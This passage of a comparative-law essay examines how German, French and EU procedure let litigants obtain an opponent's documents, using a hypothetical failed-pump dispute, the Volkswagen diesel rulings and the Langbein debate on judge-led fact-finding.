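How much detail the maker must give depends on how much the factory has given. In the implant case, the Bundesgerichtshof told the appeal court to consider whether the manufacturer's account was specific enough to oblige the distributor to explain, point by point, how the 2003 and 2007 files differed. This would reveal part of the older file before any court had ordered its production. The same could happen in version A if the factory described the test in detail and the maker claimed it concerned a different bearing.

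### The secondary burden of allegation

Sometimes a party cannot give details because everything happened inside its opponent's organisation. The German courts developed the secondary burden of allegation (*sekundäre Darlegungslast*) for this situation. Varga regards it as one of the workarounds that courts adopted because the code contained no general duty to produce documents.

The burden arises when the party that must make out its case lacks detailed knowledge of the relevant facts and cannot find out more, while its opponent knows all the essential facts and can easily and reasonably give details. The opponent must then give those details, and may have to make enquiries first. If it does not give them, the court treats the other side's allegation as admitted under section 138(3). Courts have applied the rule to embezzled money, suspected bribes and the way a warehouse company organised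 its work.

The burden of proof stays with the party making the allegation. An opponent that gives a proper account has met its duty, and that party must then prove its allegation in the usual way.

The best-known application is the Bundesgerichtshof's Volkswagen diesel judgment of 25 May 2020 (*VI ZR 252/19*). The plaintiff had bought a used VW Sharan for €31,490 in January 2014. Its engine software detected the official emissions test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during the test. Volkswagen publicly admitted using such software in September 2015, and the federal motor transport authority ordered the company to remove it.

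The buyer sued Volkswagen for intentionally harming him in a way that offended good morals. To succeed, he had to show that someone who represented the company, such as a board member, had the necessary knowledge and intent. As a used-car buyer, he had no access to the company's internal decisions. Volkswagen answered that its investigations so far had not found that any board member had commissioned the software or known about it.

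The Bundesgerichtshof agreed with the appeal court in Koblenz that this answer was inadequate. The buyer had offered enough indications that the board knew. The software was part of a strategic decision affecting all vehicles with this type of engine worldwide, and it exposed the whole group to serious risks and the people responsible to personal liability. Emission limits were also central to the company's business. Volkswagen therefore had to say what investigations it had carried out and what it had found. It had not even described its internal responsibilities or reporting duties at the time.

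Volkswagen argued that its secondary burden to state facts amounted to forbidden exploration. The court accepted that such a burden necessarily makes a party state facts that its opponent could not otherwise have learned. It considered that the constitutional rights to a fair trial and effective legal protection justified this, at least where there are sufficient indications of wrongdoing and the injured party was not involved in the events.

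Volkswagen also argued that the buyer could have named the former board members as witnesses. The court replied that this confused pleading with proof, since evidence is needed only for facts that the opponent has properly disputed. Board members who might face prosecution could also refuse to testify, which would have left the buyer without protection. The buyer was awarded the price of the car less a deduction for the kilometres he had driven, which came to €25,616.10, plus interest, in exchange for returning the car.

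In November, the Bundesgerichtshof (2021) confirmed in another diesel case that a buyer doesn't have to name the individual who acted wrongfully. The manufacturer has to explain who decided to use the software.

### An admitted fact may stay hidden

In the Volkswagen judgment, the court treated the board's knowledge as established because the company stayed silent. That helped the buyer as much as proof would have, but the court didn't learn which board members knew, when they found out or what they said to each other.

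In a second example from the judgment, the buyer alleged that an engine technician had warned the head of engine development about illegal practices in 2011. Volkswagen was not allowed to plead ignorance, so the allegation counted as admitted. The appeal court was also itself convinced that the head of development knew about the software and approved of it. That finding is some evidence of what happened, whereas an admission under section 138(3) on its own shows only that a party failed to answer properly, and the allegation might even be false.

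The difference may hardly matter to the party in court, but it matters to other people who could use the facts, such as shareholders or customers with different claims. A company threatened with losing the case will usually prefer to give details. But if those details would expose it to larger claims elsewhere, or its managers to prosecution, it may do better to keep quiet and pay. The judgment does not establish that Volkswagen reasoned this way, though any company in its position could.

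The secondary burden also requires a party only to give information, not to produce documents. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Deliktshaftung des Kraftfahrzeugherstellers im sog. Dieselabgasskandal* (2022), a case about a Mercedes camper van, an appeal court in Cologne had demanded the motor transport authority's unredacted recall notices. When the manufacturer did not produce them, the court treated the buyer's allegations as admitted and awarded him more than €53,000. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the award because the appeal court had disregarded the manufacturer's detailed explanation of its technology. A duty to produce documents can come only from sections 422 and 423 or an order under section 142.

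Still, one duty can lead to the other. If a company explains its testing programme to meet its secondary burden, its opponent learns which tests it ran and who was in charge. The opponent can then name those people as witnesses and refer to the test reports. If the factory can trigger a secondary burden, it could therefore turn version B of the pump case into version A.

That would be difficult. The secondary burden does not help the factory show that the bearing was too weak, because the factory can have an expert examine the pump. It fits better if the factory claims that the maker knowingly sold a defective product, since only the maker knows what its engineers thought. But the factory then needs some indication that the maker knew, and a single failed pump is a weak one. A series of identical failures that customers had reported before the sale would be much stronger.

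The Volkswagen buyer was in a far stronger position because, by the time he sued in 2017, the company had admitted using the software and the authority had ruled it illegal. If he had sued in early 2015 with only a suspicion about his car's exhaust, he would have been in version B. Even the Mercedes buyer, who could point to an official recall, did not have enough to support everything he alleged. The Bundesgerichtshof held that a compulsory recall does not normally justify concluding that a manufacturer deliberately deceived the authority.

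### Asking for a document nobody has mentioned

The obvious objection to the German rules is that a party cannot ask for a document it does not know about, so a party that knows less needs production more but is less likely to get it. The factory in version A can refer to the report, describe its contents and ask the court to draw conclusions if the maker refuses. In version B, the broken pump and the report are the same, but the factory does not know about the report and has almost no way to get it.

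German critics have made much the same point. Varga reports that the procedural law scholar Rolf Stürner called for a more generous approach as early as 1976, and that much of the literature criticised the 2001 reform for not creating a general duty to produce documents.

Defenders of the rules reply that broad requests invade privacy. Varga writes that continental legal systems respect the private sphere more than American law does, and that their stronger protection of people who hold evidence reflects this. Broad requests may expose private letters or personnel files, or force a company to show its technical secrets to a competitor. Excluding the public from the hearing doesn't protect those secrets, because the competitor is still in the room. The Federal Labour Court has accepted in principle that the judge or a neutral expert may examine such papers without showing them to the opponent,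 but the Bundesgerichtshof has rejected this because a party must be able to respond to the evidence against it.

The privacy argument is fairly weak for the pump report, which is a business record about a product the maker sold. The factory is a customer, not a competitor, and the maker could black out the design details. The implant ruling suggests that German judges should consider measures like redaction before refusing to order production.

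The burden on innocent parties is a more serious concern. A manufacturer with nothing to hide would still have to search ten years of test records to show that they contain no damaging report, and a plaintiff with no real case could use the cost of that search to press for a settlement. Redaction does not reduce this burden, because someone has to find and read the documents before blacking anything out.

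But German law already imposes a similar burden when there are sufficient signs of wrongdoing. Volkswagen had to investigate and report on its own managers because the buyer could point to facts that made their involvement plausible. A court could, in principle, apply the same threshold to document production and let a party with a well-founded suspicion request a narrow category of documents. This would protect manufacturers from baseless claims and help a factory that had found several identical failures, but it would do little for a factory with one broken pump and no other clue.

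## Where have continental and European rules opened wider access to an opponent's documents?

The factory in version B would probably have a better chance of getting the test report in France. Its chances would also be better in Germany if its claim concerned a patent or a cartel, or if the claimant were a person injured by the pump. In each of these fields, lawmakers have relaxed the requirement that a party identify the document it wants.

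### France: gathering evidence before the lawsuit

France has no pretrial discovery. Claimants commonly use Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure instead, especially when they suspect unfair competition, according to *French Code of Civil Procedure Article 145*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It lets anyone with a legitimate reason (*motif légitime*) to preserve or establish proof before a trial ask a judge for investigative measures. The proof must concern facts on which the outcome of a dispute may depend. The French wording, which Petroff Law Firm's *Article 145 of the French Code of civil procedure* reproduces, does not require the applicant to name a document.

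The applicant can seek the order in summary proceedings (*référé*), where the judge hears both sides, or on application (*requête*), without the other side present. An applicant who uses a *requête* has to explain why surprise is necessary. In that case, the other side learns of the order when a bailiff arrives with it, and can then ask the judge to withdraw it.

A French judge can quickly authorise a party to gather evidence under Article 145. In a dispute that reached the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023), the French company Thales believed that Philips was using lawsuits to force it into licence terms that broke European competition law. Thales applied on 9 November 2021, and six days later the judge authorised it to have a bailiff of its choice gather evidence.

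A search by a bailiff has an advantage over American discovery because the company under suspicion does not decide which of its files are relevant. A bailiff given a pump's model number and the words "endurance test" would copy whatever matched, but might miss records of the test if the maker's engineers had called it a "fatigue trial".

The factory can't fix this by asking for everything, because French courts allow only measures that are limited in time and subject matter and proportionate to their aim. The radio station Sud Radio ran into this limit when it asked for an expert to examine a polling institute's surveys. The appeal court treated the request as a "general investigation" into the institute's activity. It also thought Sud Radio must already know how the surveys worked, because the station belonged to an advertising group of independent stations. Sud Radio challenged this reasoning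 before France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2021).

A factory that asked for every document on the reliability of the maker's pumps would risk the same answer. It could more safely ask for the endurance tests of one model from the three years before the sale, explaining that the bearing had seized. It would still not need to know that any test had taken place.

In a later case that also involved the secrecy of lawyers' papers, the Cour de cassation (2023) held that a fair trial implies that each party can prove what it needs to succeed.

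Once a French lawsuit is under way, a party can ask the judge to order the production of documents under Articles 138 to 142 of the Code of civil procedure. Articles 138 and 139 cover documents held by outsiders, and Article 142 extends the same procedure to documents held by the parties (English translation in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 142 of the French Code of civil procedure*). If the request seems justified, the judge orders production of the original, a copy or an extract, and can add a periodic penalty for delay. The order takes effect at once, but under Article 141 the judge can change or withdraw it if the holder has a legitimate reason for not complying.

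This is closer to the German court's discretionary power, and a party that can't say what it is looking for will struggle to use it. Article 146 also bars judges from ordering investigative measures to make up for a party's failure to provide evidence. French courts don't apply that bar to requests under Article 145, so a factory without proof has good reason to go to the judge before it sues.

### Patent inspections in Germany

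A patent owner may suspect that a rival is using a patented manufacturing process inside its factory, where the owner can't see it. The easiest way to find out is to buy the product and take it apart, according to *Gathering of information*, a World Intellectual Property Organization guide to German practice. But some features of a process leave no trace in the product.

Section 140c of the Patent Act, which implements a European Union directive, allows a patent owner to demand a document or the inspection of a device or process if infringement is sufficiently likely. The owner must separate the features it is sure about from those it only suspects, and explain the basis for its suspicion. A suspicion with a stated basis is therefore enough, whereas in an ordinary civil case a request based on the same suspicion would probably count as exploratory.

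The Düsseldorf courts have used this section to develop a procedure for inspecting a company without warning. It combines an order to take expert evidence before any lawsuit with a preliminary injunction that requires the company to tolerate the inspection. When the court-appointed expert arrives, they typically have to give the company time to call its lawyers, for example two hours. If the company refuses entry, a bailiff can enforce the order, with police help and, where necessary, a search warrant.

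The order should allow the expert to take photographs and screenshots and to dismantle equipment if that does no lasting damage. It can also allow software to be copied and require the company to hand over its passwords. Only the bailiff, not the expert, may seize items, and only if the order expressly provides for it.

The patent owner's lawyers may attend the inspection, but the owner may not. Afterwards the expert writes a report on whether the company infringes, and the lawyers receive it in full on condition that they keep it from the owner. The court decides whether the owner may read it. If the report contains trade secrets and does not confirm the suspected infringement, the owner never sees it. If infringement looks likely, the court may release the report, often with passages blacked out.

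The Bundesgerichtshof has accepted the Düsseldorf practice, under which someone on the owner's side sees the secret papers and can respond to them. It has rejected letting a judge or expert examine papers that the opponent cannot see at all. Even under the Düsseldorf practice, a lawyer who can't show a drawing to the client's engineers may miss what it means.

For finding an adverse fact, this procedure is in some ways stronger than American discovery, because the company has no time to remove evidence and an independent specialist does the search. But it is rare, and according to WIPO even the courts that regularly hear patent cases deal with only a handful of such applications a year. It is also limited to patent disputes such as copying. A competitor that suspected the maker of copying its patented bearing could have an expert inspect the maker's workshop, but the factory whose pump broke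 because of that bearing could not, because it has no patent.

### Cartels

Members of a cartel keep their agreement secret, and a customer who overpaid may have only invoices as evidence. In 2014 the European Union passed Directive 2014/104 on damages claims for breaches of competition law. Under Article 5, a claimant must first show that its claim is plausible, using the facts and evidence reasonably available to it. The court can then order the defendant or a third party to disclose particular items or "relevant categories of evidence", which it must define as precisely and narrowly as the available facts permit.

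By requesting a category of documents, a claimant can obtain one it didn't know existed. The directive limits such requests through a proportionality test. The court considers how well the available facts support the claim, what the search would cost and whether the material contains confidential information. It must also guard against unspecific searches that are unlikely to find anything relevant.

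Germany put these rules into section 33g of its competition act, and its Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on how much a claimant must show to get an opponent's documents. The German government's product liability bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), borrows the same standard and cites that ruling. According to the bill's explanatory notes, a coherent account and concrete indications that make the claim somewhat probable are usually enough.

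In *PACCAR* (2022), the European Court of Justice held that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting information it already holds. Such an order is close to an American interrogatory, because the claimant gets an answer to a question as well as existing documents.

Article 6 forbids courts to order disclosure of a leniency statement, in which a cartel member confesses to the competition authority in return for a lower fine or none, or of a settlement submission, whatever the claimant shows. These are probably the most damaging documents in the case. But if customers could use a confession in court, fewer companies would confess, and some cartels would never come to light. Courts can still order disclosure of emails and price lists that existed before the statement, so the customer has to work from those instead of the confession.

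### Defective products

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the newest rules in the Product Liability Directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaced a law from 1985. Article 9 covers disclosure and Article 10 covers the burden of proof. Sections 19 and 20 of the German bill implement them.

Under section 19, once a claimant has sued and presented facts and evidence that make the claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence under its control, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The wording does not require the claimant to say which documents exist. A defendant that needs evidence for its defence can obtain disclosure in the same way.

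To protect trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees the material, but at least one person from each party must have access, along with its lawyers. This gives the claimant more access than the Düsseldorf practice does. The court can also order a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could matter a great deal if the evidence is ten years of sensor data.

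If the defendant disobeys the order, section 20 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. Unlike the penalty in the ordinary rules, this presumption works just as well when the claimant can't describe the missing evidence. The defendant can try to rebut it, and the claimant may still have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

Section 20 helps even a claimant who has received the evidence but can't make sense of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is probable, which is a lower standard of proof than German law usually requires.

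A maker determined to hide the report could still evade these rules, because it searches its own files. It could hand over nine satisfactory test reports and withhold the tenth. The court applies the presumption only if it finds that something relevant is missing, and a claimant in version B has no obvious way to show that. A maker could also openly refuse to disclose the report and accept the presumption.

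The factory cannot use these rules because they compensate only natural persons and exclude damage to the defective product and to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the pump burst and injured the maintenance foreman, the foreman could sue the maker and ask for the endurance tests. The factory would have to seek the same tests under the ordinary rules.

The foreman would also need a new pump, because the directive applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, but a correction in the Official Journal changed it (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). The Bundestag was scheduled to vote on the German act on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed it that week, according to the governing coalition's press release,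 *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The act applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Under the bill, the 1989 law continues to govern products first sold or put into service before then, so the first disputes about disclosure are likely to be some way off.

BDI's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), the German industry federation's entry in the parliamentary lobby register, objects to the wider scope of liability, the disclosure duties and the easier proof. The federal government seems to expect little disruption. It estimates that the disclosure rules will cost about €26,000 a year for all companies nationwide and €35,000 for all the state courts. A single large American case could easily cost more, so the government either expects very few disclosure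 orders or has underestimated what a search costs.

### Borrowing another country's procedure

A party to a German lawsuit can sometimes use American discovery without suing in America. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. section 1782, a United States district court can order a person in its district to testify or produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding. WIPO says this is very popular in German patent cases, to obtain both technical information and licence agreements, and that American courts do not read the statute narrowly.

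In the leading case, *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the applicant need not show that the foreign court could have ordered the same production. The American judge can still refuse the request, and considers, among other things, whether the foreign court would welcome the help, whether the applicant is trying to get around foreign limits on gathering proof, and whether the request is too burdensome.

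Even in version B, the factory could request the test reports by category in the United States if the pump maker had an American subsidiary that kept a copy. Without such a subsidiary, the factory probably could not. Disclosure would then depend on where the maker does business, which is unrelated to the merits of the claim.

A Munich court held in 2018, in *Qualcomm v. Apple*, that a German plaintiff has no procedural duty to use section 1782. The American proceedings can delay the German case, and WIPO suggests that a plaintiff may do better to rely on the defendant's secondary burden of allegation.

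The Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 lets a court in one country ask a court in another to take evidence for it. Under Article 23, a country can declare that it will not carry out requests for the pretrial discovery of documents. Germany made that declaration and for decades refused all such requests. Since 1 July 2022, as Scherpf and Gontard explain, German courts may carry them out under certain conditions.

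The conditions remove much of the access that the change allowed. The foreign court must specify the documents precisely, and a party to the case must have them. Scherpf and Gontard therefore expect little practical effect. An American plaintiff who doesn't know that the pump report exists can't meet the first condition, much as the factory couldn't in a German court. An American judge with jurisdiction over the maker can usually avoid the problem by ordering production directly under the federal rules.

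### Access by subject matter

| Route | Who can use it | What the applicant must show | Who searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Article 145 | Anyone, before a lawsuit | A legitimate reason and a limited request | Often a bailiff or an expert |
| German patent inspection | A patent owner | Sufficient likelihood of infringement | A court-appointed expert |
| Cartel damages | Either party | For a claimant, a plausible claim and a narrow category | The holder |
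| Product liability | An injured individual, or the defendant | For a claimant, a plausible claim | The holder |
| Section 1782 | A party to a foreign case, among others | Use in that case, subject to the judge's discretion | The holder |

None of these routes requires the applicant to know that a particular document exists. German courts already handle requests for unknown documents in cartel cases. They keep out speculative claims by requiring some evidence for the claim, and a judge controls the scope of each order. This weakens one defence of the ordinary German rule, that a continental court cannot allow such requests without adopting all of American discovery.

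Cavallini and Cirillo, in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems*, see a partial convergence, with American judges managing cases more actively and continental systems able to benefit from party-led discovery at the start of a lawsuit. The German exceptions fit that description only loosely, because European law required most of them. The German government lists comparable provisions in competition, copyright and patent law, which all implement European directives, and one for investor test cases, which does not. The product liability bill also implements European requirements, and even the industry federation BDI welcomed that it adds no further national burdens.

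The ban on exploratory requests still applies to ordinary commercial disputes, so a company suing over a broken machine, an unpaid invoice or a failed software project has to identify the document it wants. The fact that lawmakers left the rule alone in these cases doesn't show that it works well there. They made exceptions where one side plainly held nearly all the proof, but a factory suing over a broken machine faces the same problem, at least regarding what the maker's engineers knew.

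The handful of patent inspections a year is a count of applications. An application can end with an expert finding nothing, so the count doesn't show how many damaging documents these routes have brought out.

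## Does judge-led fact-finding get closer to the truth?

John Langbein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that it does. In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), he proposed that American judges, instead of the parties' lawyers, should take the lead in gathering facts. Lawyers would still plead, argue the law and suggest lines of inquiry, as they do in Germany. His case rests on four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others:

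1. Lawyers who prepare and question their own witnesses distort what the witnesses say.
2. Experts hired by the parties lose their credibility, even when they are right.
3. A judge who controls the order of the evidence can take the decisive issue first and stop if it settles the case.
4. Career judges who must justify their findings to a higher court have reasons to be careful.

The claim about the order of evidence is mainly about cost, and the other three are about accuracy. All four concern evidence that the court can already reach, so they don't show how a court would obtain a test report that the pump maker has kept to itself.

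### Prepared witnesses

An American lawyer may interview a witness, rehearse the testimony, attend the deposition and rehearse again before trial. Langbein thought each step gave the lawyer another chance to shape the story, and wrote that coaching "disgraces our civil justice". He doubted that cross-examination could correct the problem. The evidence scholar John Wigmore had called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering the truth, but Langbein called this "nothing more than an article of faith" (quoted in Bryan, 2003, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*).

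Kötz uses Robert Traver's novel *Anatomy of a Murder* to illustrate the problem. The defence lawyer explains to his client what kind of facts would support a plea of impaired mental capacity, and the client supplies them only after hearing this.

Ronald Allen, Stefan Köck, Kurt Riechenberg and Toby Rosen replied to Langbein in 1988 with *A Plea for More Details and Fewer Generalities in Comparative Scholarship*. They argued that German judges distort testimony too, citing Caesar-Wolf's study of how judges dictate it for the record. They read the study as showing that a judge may change what a witness said, or even lead the witness to a statement that fits the judge's own view of the case.

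Bohlander later confirmed part of this in *The German Advantage Revisited*, drawing on his work as a judge at the German regional court in Meiningen in the 1990s. He writes that judges often polish a witness's wording, partly to spare the witness embarrassment, and he considers this questionable but harmless as long as the meaning stays the same. When the judge dictates the record onto tape in front of the witness and the parties, they usually waive their right to hear it played back, but the parties can still ask for corrections when the transcript arrives.

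German questioning has other risks. Kötz points out that a witness who has to tell a connected story may fill the gaps with half-truths. Prahl, a judge at the appeal court in Hamm, adds in *Beware of Judging a Book just by its Cover* that witnesses like to please the court and may give the answer they think it expects.

Langbein returned to the subject in *Trashing the German Advantage* (1988), asking how anyone could defend coaching witnesses in the name of truth and pointing out that lawyers for both sides watch the German judge at work. He seems to have the stronger argument. When a judge misstates testimony, both lawyers are present and at least one has a reason to object. Coaching happens in private, so the other side sees only the result.

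Witness preparation could matter in version A of the pump case, where the factory knows about the report. An American maker's lawyer could spend hours teaching the test engineer to answer each question truthfully but as narrowly as possible. A German judge would probably hear a less rehearsed account. In version B, the engineer's unrehearsed testimony helps only if somebody asks about testing.

### Hired experts

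Langbein wrote, "Credible expertise must be neutral expertise." He argued that if each side pays an expert to disagree with the other's, courts learn to distrust all experts, including those who are right.

Kötz has advised German courts on foreign law as a court-appointed expert and given evidence on German law in London as an expert hired by a party. In London he found it hard not to join the client's team. He describes being tempted to conceal doubts, play down the weak parts of the case, and quiet his conscience with the thought that the other side would have its own expert. This is one man's recollection, but he had no obvious reason to make such a damaging admission. A doubt that an expert conceals is an adverse fact, and the opposing expert can raise it only if it shows in the material both experts have.

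Allen and his co-authors feared that under the German alternative the court's expert becomes a secret judge, whose opinion the court adopts in stock phrases. They also thought that judges hesitate to appoint experts at all, because doing so undermines their own authority. These objections tend to conflict, though each could be true of different judges.

Bohlander writes that, in his experience, German judges appoint experts quite often, and that he never felt he was giving away the decision. If a report was unconvincing or a layman could not follow it, the judge would have the expert redo it or appoint another. Many experts earn a good part of their living from court appointments, which gives them a strong incentive to do the work well.

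An expert who hopes for the next appointment has a reason to be clear, prompt and neutral, but perhaps also a reason not to raise complications that nobody asked about. An American party's expert is paid to find complications in the other side's case. A neutral expert is probably better at admitting the weaknesses of an opinion, and a hostile one better at finding them.

### Taking the decisive issue first

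Langbein mocked American litigators for investigating everything, provided that they can bill for it. Allen and his co-authors wondered how a German judge could do better, since nobody can know at the start which issue is the "jugular", the debate's term for the issue that will decide the case.

According to Bohlander, the burden of proof usually decides the outcome when evidence is missing. He imagines a driver who sues for 25,000 marks for repairs to a new Mercedes after a collision. The defendant disputes everything, including who was driving, who owned the Mercedes and what the repairs cost. The plaintiff names witnesses for the driving and the ownership, but offers no evidence of the cost. The court will dismiss the claim without hearing any witnesses, because it would fail even if they all confirmed the plaintiff's account of the driving and the ownership.

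Bohlander answers the question about the decisive facts well. He accepts that these facts may change once the court has heard the evidence, and insists only that the judge's initial view determines which evidence the court looks at to begin with.

But hearing witnesses in an efficient order can keep a fact from the court. Bohlander explains that the judge normally hears the plaintiff's witnesses on the basis of the claim first. If they fail to persuade the judge that the plaintiff's story might be true, the judge dismisses the case without hearing the defendant's witnesses. In version B, the maker may have named its head of production to testify that the bearing was sound. If the judge dismisses the case before hearing that witness, the factory's lawyer can't ask how the company knew. The answer might have led to the test report.

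Settlement can have the same effect. Bohlander writes that before hearing any witnesses, the judge summarises the case as it stands on paper and usually asks whether the parties will settle, often proposing rough terms. The lawyers have a reason to agree, since they earn their fee without going through the evidence. Allen and his co-authors pointed out that about 90% of American civil cases settle too, but American parties who settle after discovery have seen at least some of each other's documents. In version B, a German factory that settles at the judge's suggestion does so without knowing about the report, as does an American factory that settles early to avoid the cost of discovery.

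### Is costly procedure worth having?

In *The American Advantage*, Gross (1987) conceded that German litigation is cheaper and quicker. He defended the American system by arguing that efficiency is a poor measure of a legal system. Expensive litigation discourages people from suing, so they settle more of their affairs without the law, which he thought might be a good thing. He admitted that his arguments did not entirely convince him.

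Bernstein replied that the cost does not disappear. American companies fear ending up in court, so they pay lawyers to write long contracts that anticipate every dispute. Everyone who signs such a contract pays for it, including the great majority who would never have sued.

We can't tell from either argument which courts get the facts right. If anything, the deterrent effect that Gross describes makes American procedure worse at exposing adverse facts, because a factory that cannot afford discovery will not see the test report, however broad the rules are.

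### The incentives of career judges

German judges usually join the bench early in their careers and work their way up. Langbein thought well of the results. In a passage that Bernstein quotes, he admits that he distrusts the state court in Cook County, Illinois, where some judges had turned out to be crooks. He was uneasy about giving such people more power. He did not think America needed a German-style career judiciary, but he wanted the states to choose judges more like the federal system does.

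Allen and his co-authors answered that nobody had shown that people trained as judges from the start do the job better than those who first spent years practicing law. Gross was willing to accept that German courts judge more consistently, because professional judges write detailed reasons that an appeal court can check. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, and German courts might consistently make some kinds of error more often than American courts and other kinds less often.

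One of Langbein's reasons for confidence has weakened since he wrote. In 1985, a party that lost at first instance could ask the appeal court to look at the facts afresh and hear the witnesses again. A reform ended this in 2002. Prahl thinks this change alone should make readers reconsider some of the supposed German advantages, and notes that little of the English-language literature mentions it.

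Judges still worry about appeals, though perhaps not in the way Langbein had in mind. Bohlander describes a case in which the crucial witness told the judge he knew nothing about the matter and had no idea why he was there. The judge recorded this, excused the witness and dismissed the claim. The appeal court sent the case back because the judge should have asked the witness again, more thoroughly, whether he really knew nothing.

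Bohlander suspects that some appeal judges use reversals of this kind to reduce their own caseloads. He also writes that the code lets trial judges exclude evidence that a party offers too late, but appeal courts had overturned so many exclusions that most judges had become afraid to do so. This helps a party that comes across a document damaging to its opponent halfway through the case, because the judge will probably admit it.

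German judges have an incentive to be thorough about whatever the parties have raised, but little reason to look for a document that nobody has mentioned. Bohlander writes that a court will almost never search for evidence that the pleadings don't hint at, and that a judge who did so might even be challenged for bias.

### Lon Fuller's warning

The best-known argument against having judges investigate comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. An investigator needs an early theory of the case to know where to look. Fuller thought that this theory "tends, quickly and imperceptibly, to become a fixed conclusion". The investigator is then struck by evidence that fits the theory and pays less attention to evidence that doesn't. If two lawyers each develop a theory and the judge waits, the judge can hear both before settling on one.

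Gross, who defends American procedure on other grounds, called Fuller's claim a reasonable hypothesis without evidence and thought the opposite might be equally likely. An active judge can test a first guess by asking another question, which a passive judge cannot do. Fuller had compared a judge's early theory to a diagnosis, and Gross observed that people expect good doctors to be sceptical of their first impressions. He thought the outcome depends less on human psychology than on how a country selects, trains and supervises its judges.

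German law also has rules that work against a judge's fixed theory of the case. The constitution guarantees each party the right to be heard. The judge must point out what a party has overlooked and, as Prahl explains, any significant point that the court sees differently from both parties. The judge must then give written reasons for the judgment.

Suppose the judge in the pump case becomes convinced early on that the factory let the pump run dry. If neither side has treated dry running as decisive, the duty to hear both sides requires the judge to tell them. The factory can then answer with the test in version A, but has nothing to answer with in version B. The duty lets the parties challenge the judge's theory with what they already know, but it doesn't give them new facts about the case. The judge writes the reasons for the decision even later, and a judge with a fixed conclusion can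 usually find reasons to support it.

Fuller's warning was about someone who directs an inquiry, which a German civil judge does only in part. It applies with more force to the German administrative courts, which investigate for themselves. In a civil court it applies mostly to questioning and record-keeping, because the judge who has formed a theory also asks the first questions and dictates the answers into the record. Psychologists have tested whether early theories bias judgment in this way, though mostly with students in laboratories.

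### Asking questions and getting documents

Most of the dispute over Langbein's article is about who should question witnesses and choose experts. He has a good case on those matters, but a much weaker one on obtaining documents. These issues are often confused because they are all called "fact-gathering".

Langbein knew that German courts are hostile to fishing expeditions, and that German lawyers do not usually search for evidence their clients don't know about. Bohlander agrees about the lawyers. He writes that a lawyer might investigate if the case were important and paid well enough, but that he never saw it happen in his time as a judge. He says lawyers rely on the court to tell them if it needs more evidence, and then mostly ask the client to look for it.

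So the lawyers wait for the judge, and the judge will almost never look for something the pleadings don't suggest. In version B, only the maker's own staff look for the test report, and they don't want to find it.

Kötz called Langbein's article brilliant but still argued for American discovery. Americans rely on private lawsuits to police product safety, cartels and company managers, while Europeans rely more on public authorities. A plaintiff doing a regulator's work needs strong tools to find the truth, even if they intrude somewhat on privacy. Kötz rejected the idea of giving those tools to judges, mainly because a judge would not search as thoroughly as the parties' lawyers. He thought the German method worked best in small disputes between private parties that raise no public question.

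The pump case does not fit neatly into either group. The factory only wants its money back, but the report is about a product the maker has presumably sold to others.

Gross points out that party-led procedure has no systematic way of obtaining evidence that neither party thinks will help it. This gap matters for facts that embarrass both sides, since a fact that hurts one party usually helps the other. The factory, for example, would want the report. But if the report also recorded that the maker had warned the factory about the bearing before the sale, each side might prefer to leave it alone. An ordinary German court would probably not find the report either.

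Bernstein argued that Americans already trust non-partisan fact-finding when the stakes are high, citing the Warren Commission on President Kennedy's assassination and the Rogers Commission on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Commission members and their staff questioned the witnesses instead of leaving the inquiry to opposing lawyers, and people without special training seem to have learned the job quickly.

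The example is a good one for commissions, but it is not evidence that a German civil court would have found the test report. Bernstein himself points out that a commission, unlike a German civil judge, can decide which witnesses to call. An investigator with a staff and the power to follow leads might well have found the report.

### Borrowing only the questioning

If Langbein is mostly right about witnesses and experts and mostly wrong about documents, an obvious reform would be to keep American discovery but let the judge do the questioning. John Reitz doubted this would work. In *Why We Probably Cannot Adopt the German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1990), he argued that judge-led fact-finding would require changes to many other basic features of American procedure.

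Part of his evidence was Rule 614 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a federal judge call witnesses without a request from either party, something a German civil judge may not do. According to Bryan, Reitz reported that American judges never use this power. In American practice, each side is expected to win or lose on the evidence it presents.

Kötz gives a more practical explanation. An American judge comes to trial knowing little more than the complaint and a few other filings, while the lawyers may have worked with the documents for years. Questioning a witness well requires having studied the file, which a German judge has done before the first witness testifies.

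The law professor Oscar Chase went further, claiming that American culture is too suspicious of authority to accept such judges. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, rejected this as a stereotype that hides the injustices of the American system and excuses people from fixing them. He was right to be impatient with it, because "culture" explains very little unless someone identifies which practice would obstruct judge-led fact-finding.

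This answer doesn't resolve Reitz's objection, which is about how the parts of a procedure fit together. A judge who questions witnesses before the lawyers do needs time to read the file, which may run to millions of pages after American discovery. Prahl mentions the related worry that a really big case would overwhelm one German judge, or even a panel of three. More judges and assistants would help. They would cost a good deal of money, but expense is a different kind of obstacle from national character.

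The continuous trial that juries require is also part of the explanation, but cannot be all of it. Kötz notes that civil juries have almost disappeared in England, yet the English court where he testified still let each party choose its own expert and cross-examine the other's.

### Evidence from real cases

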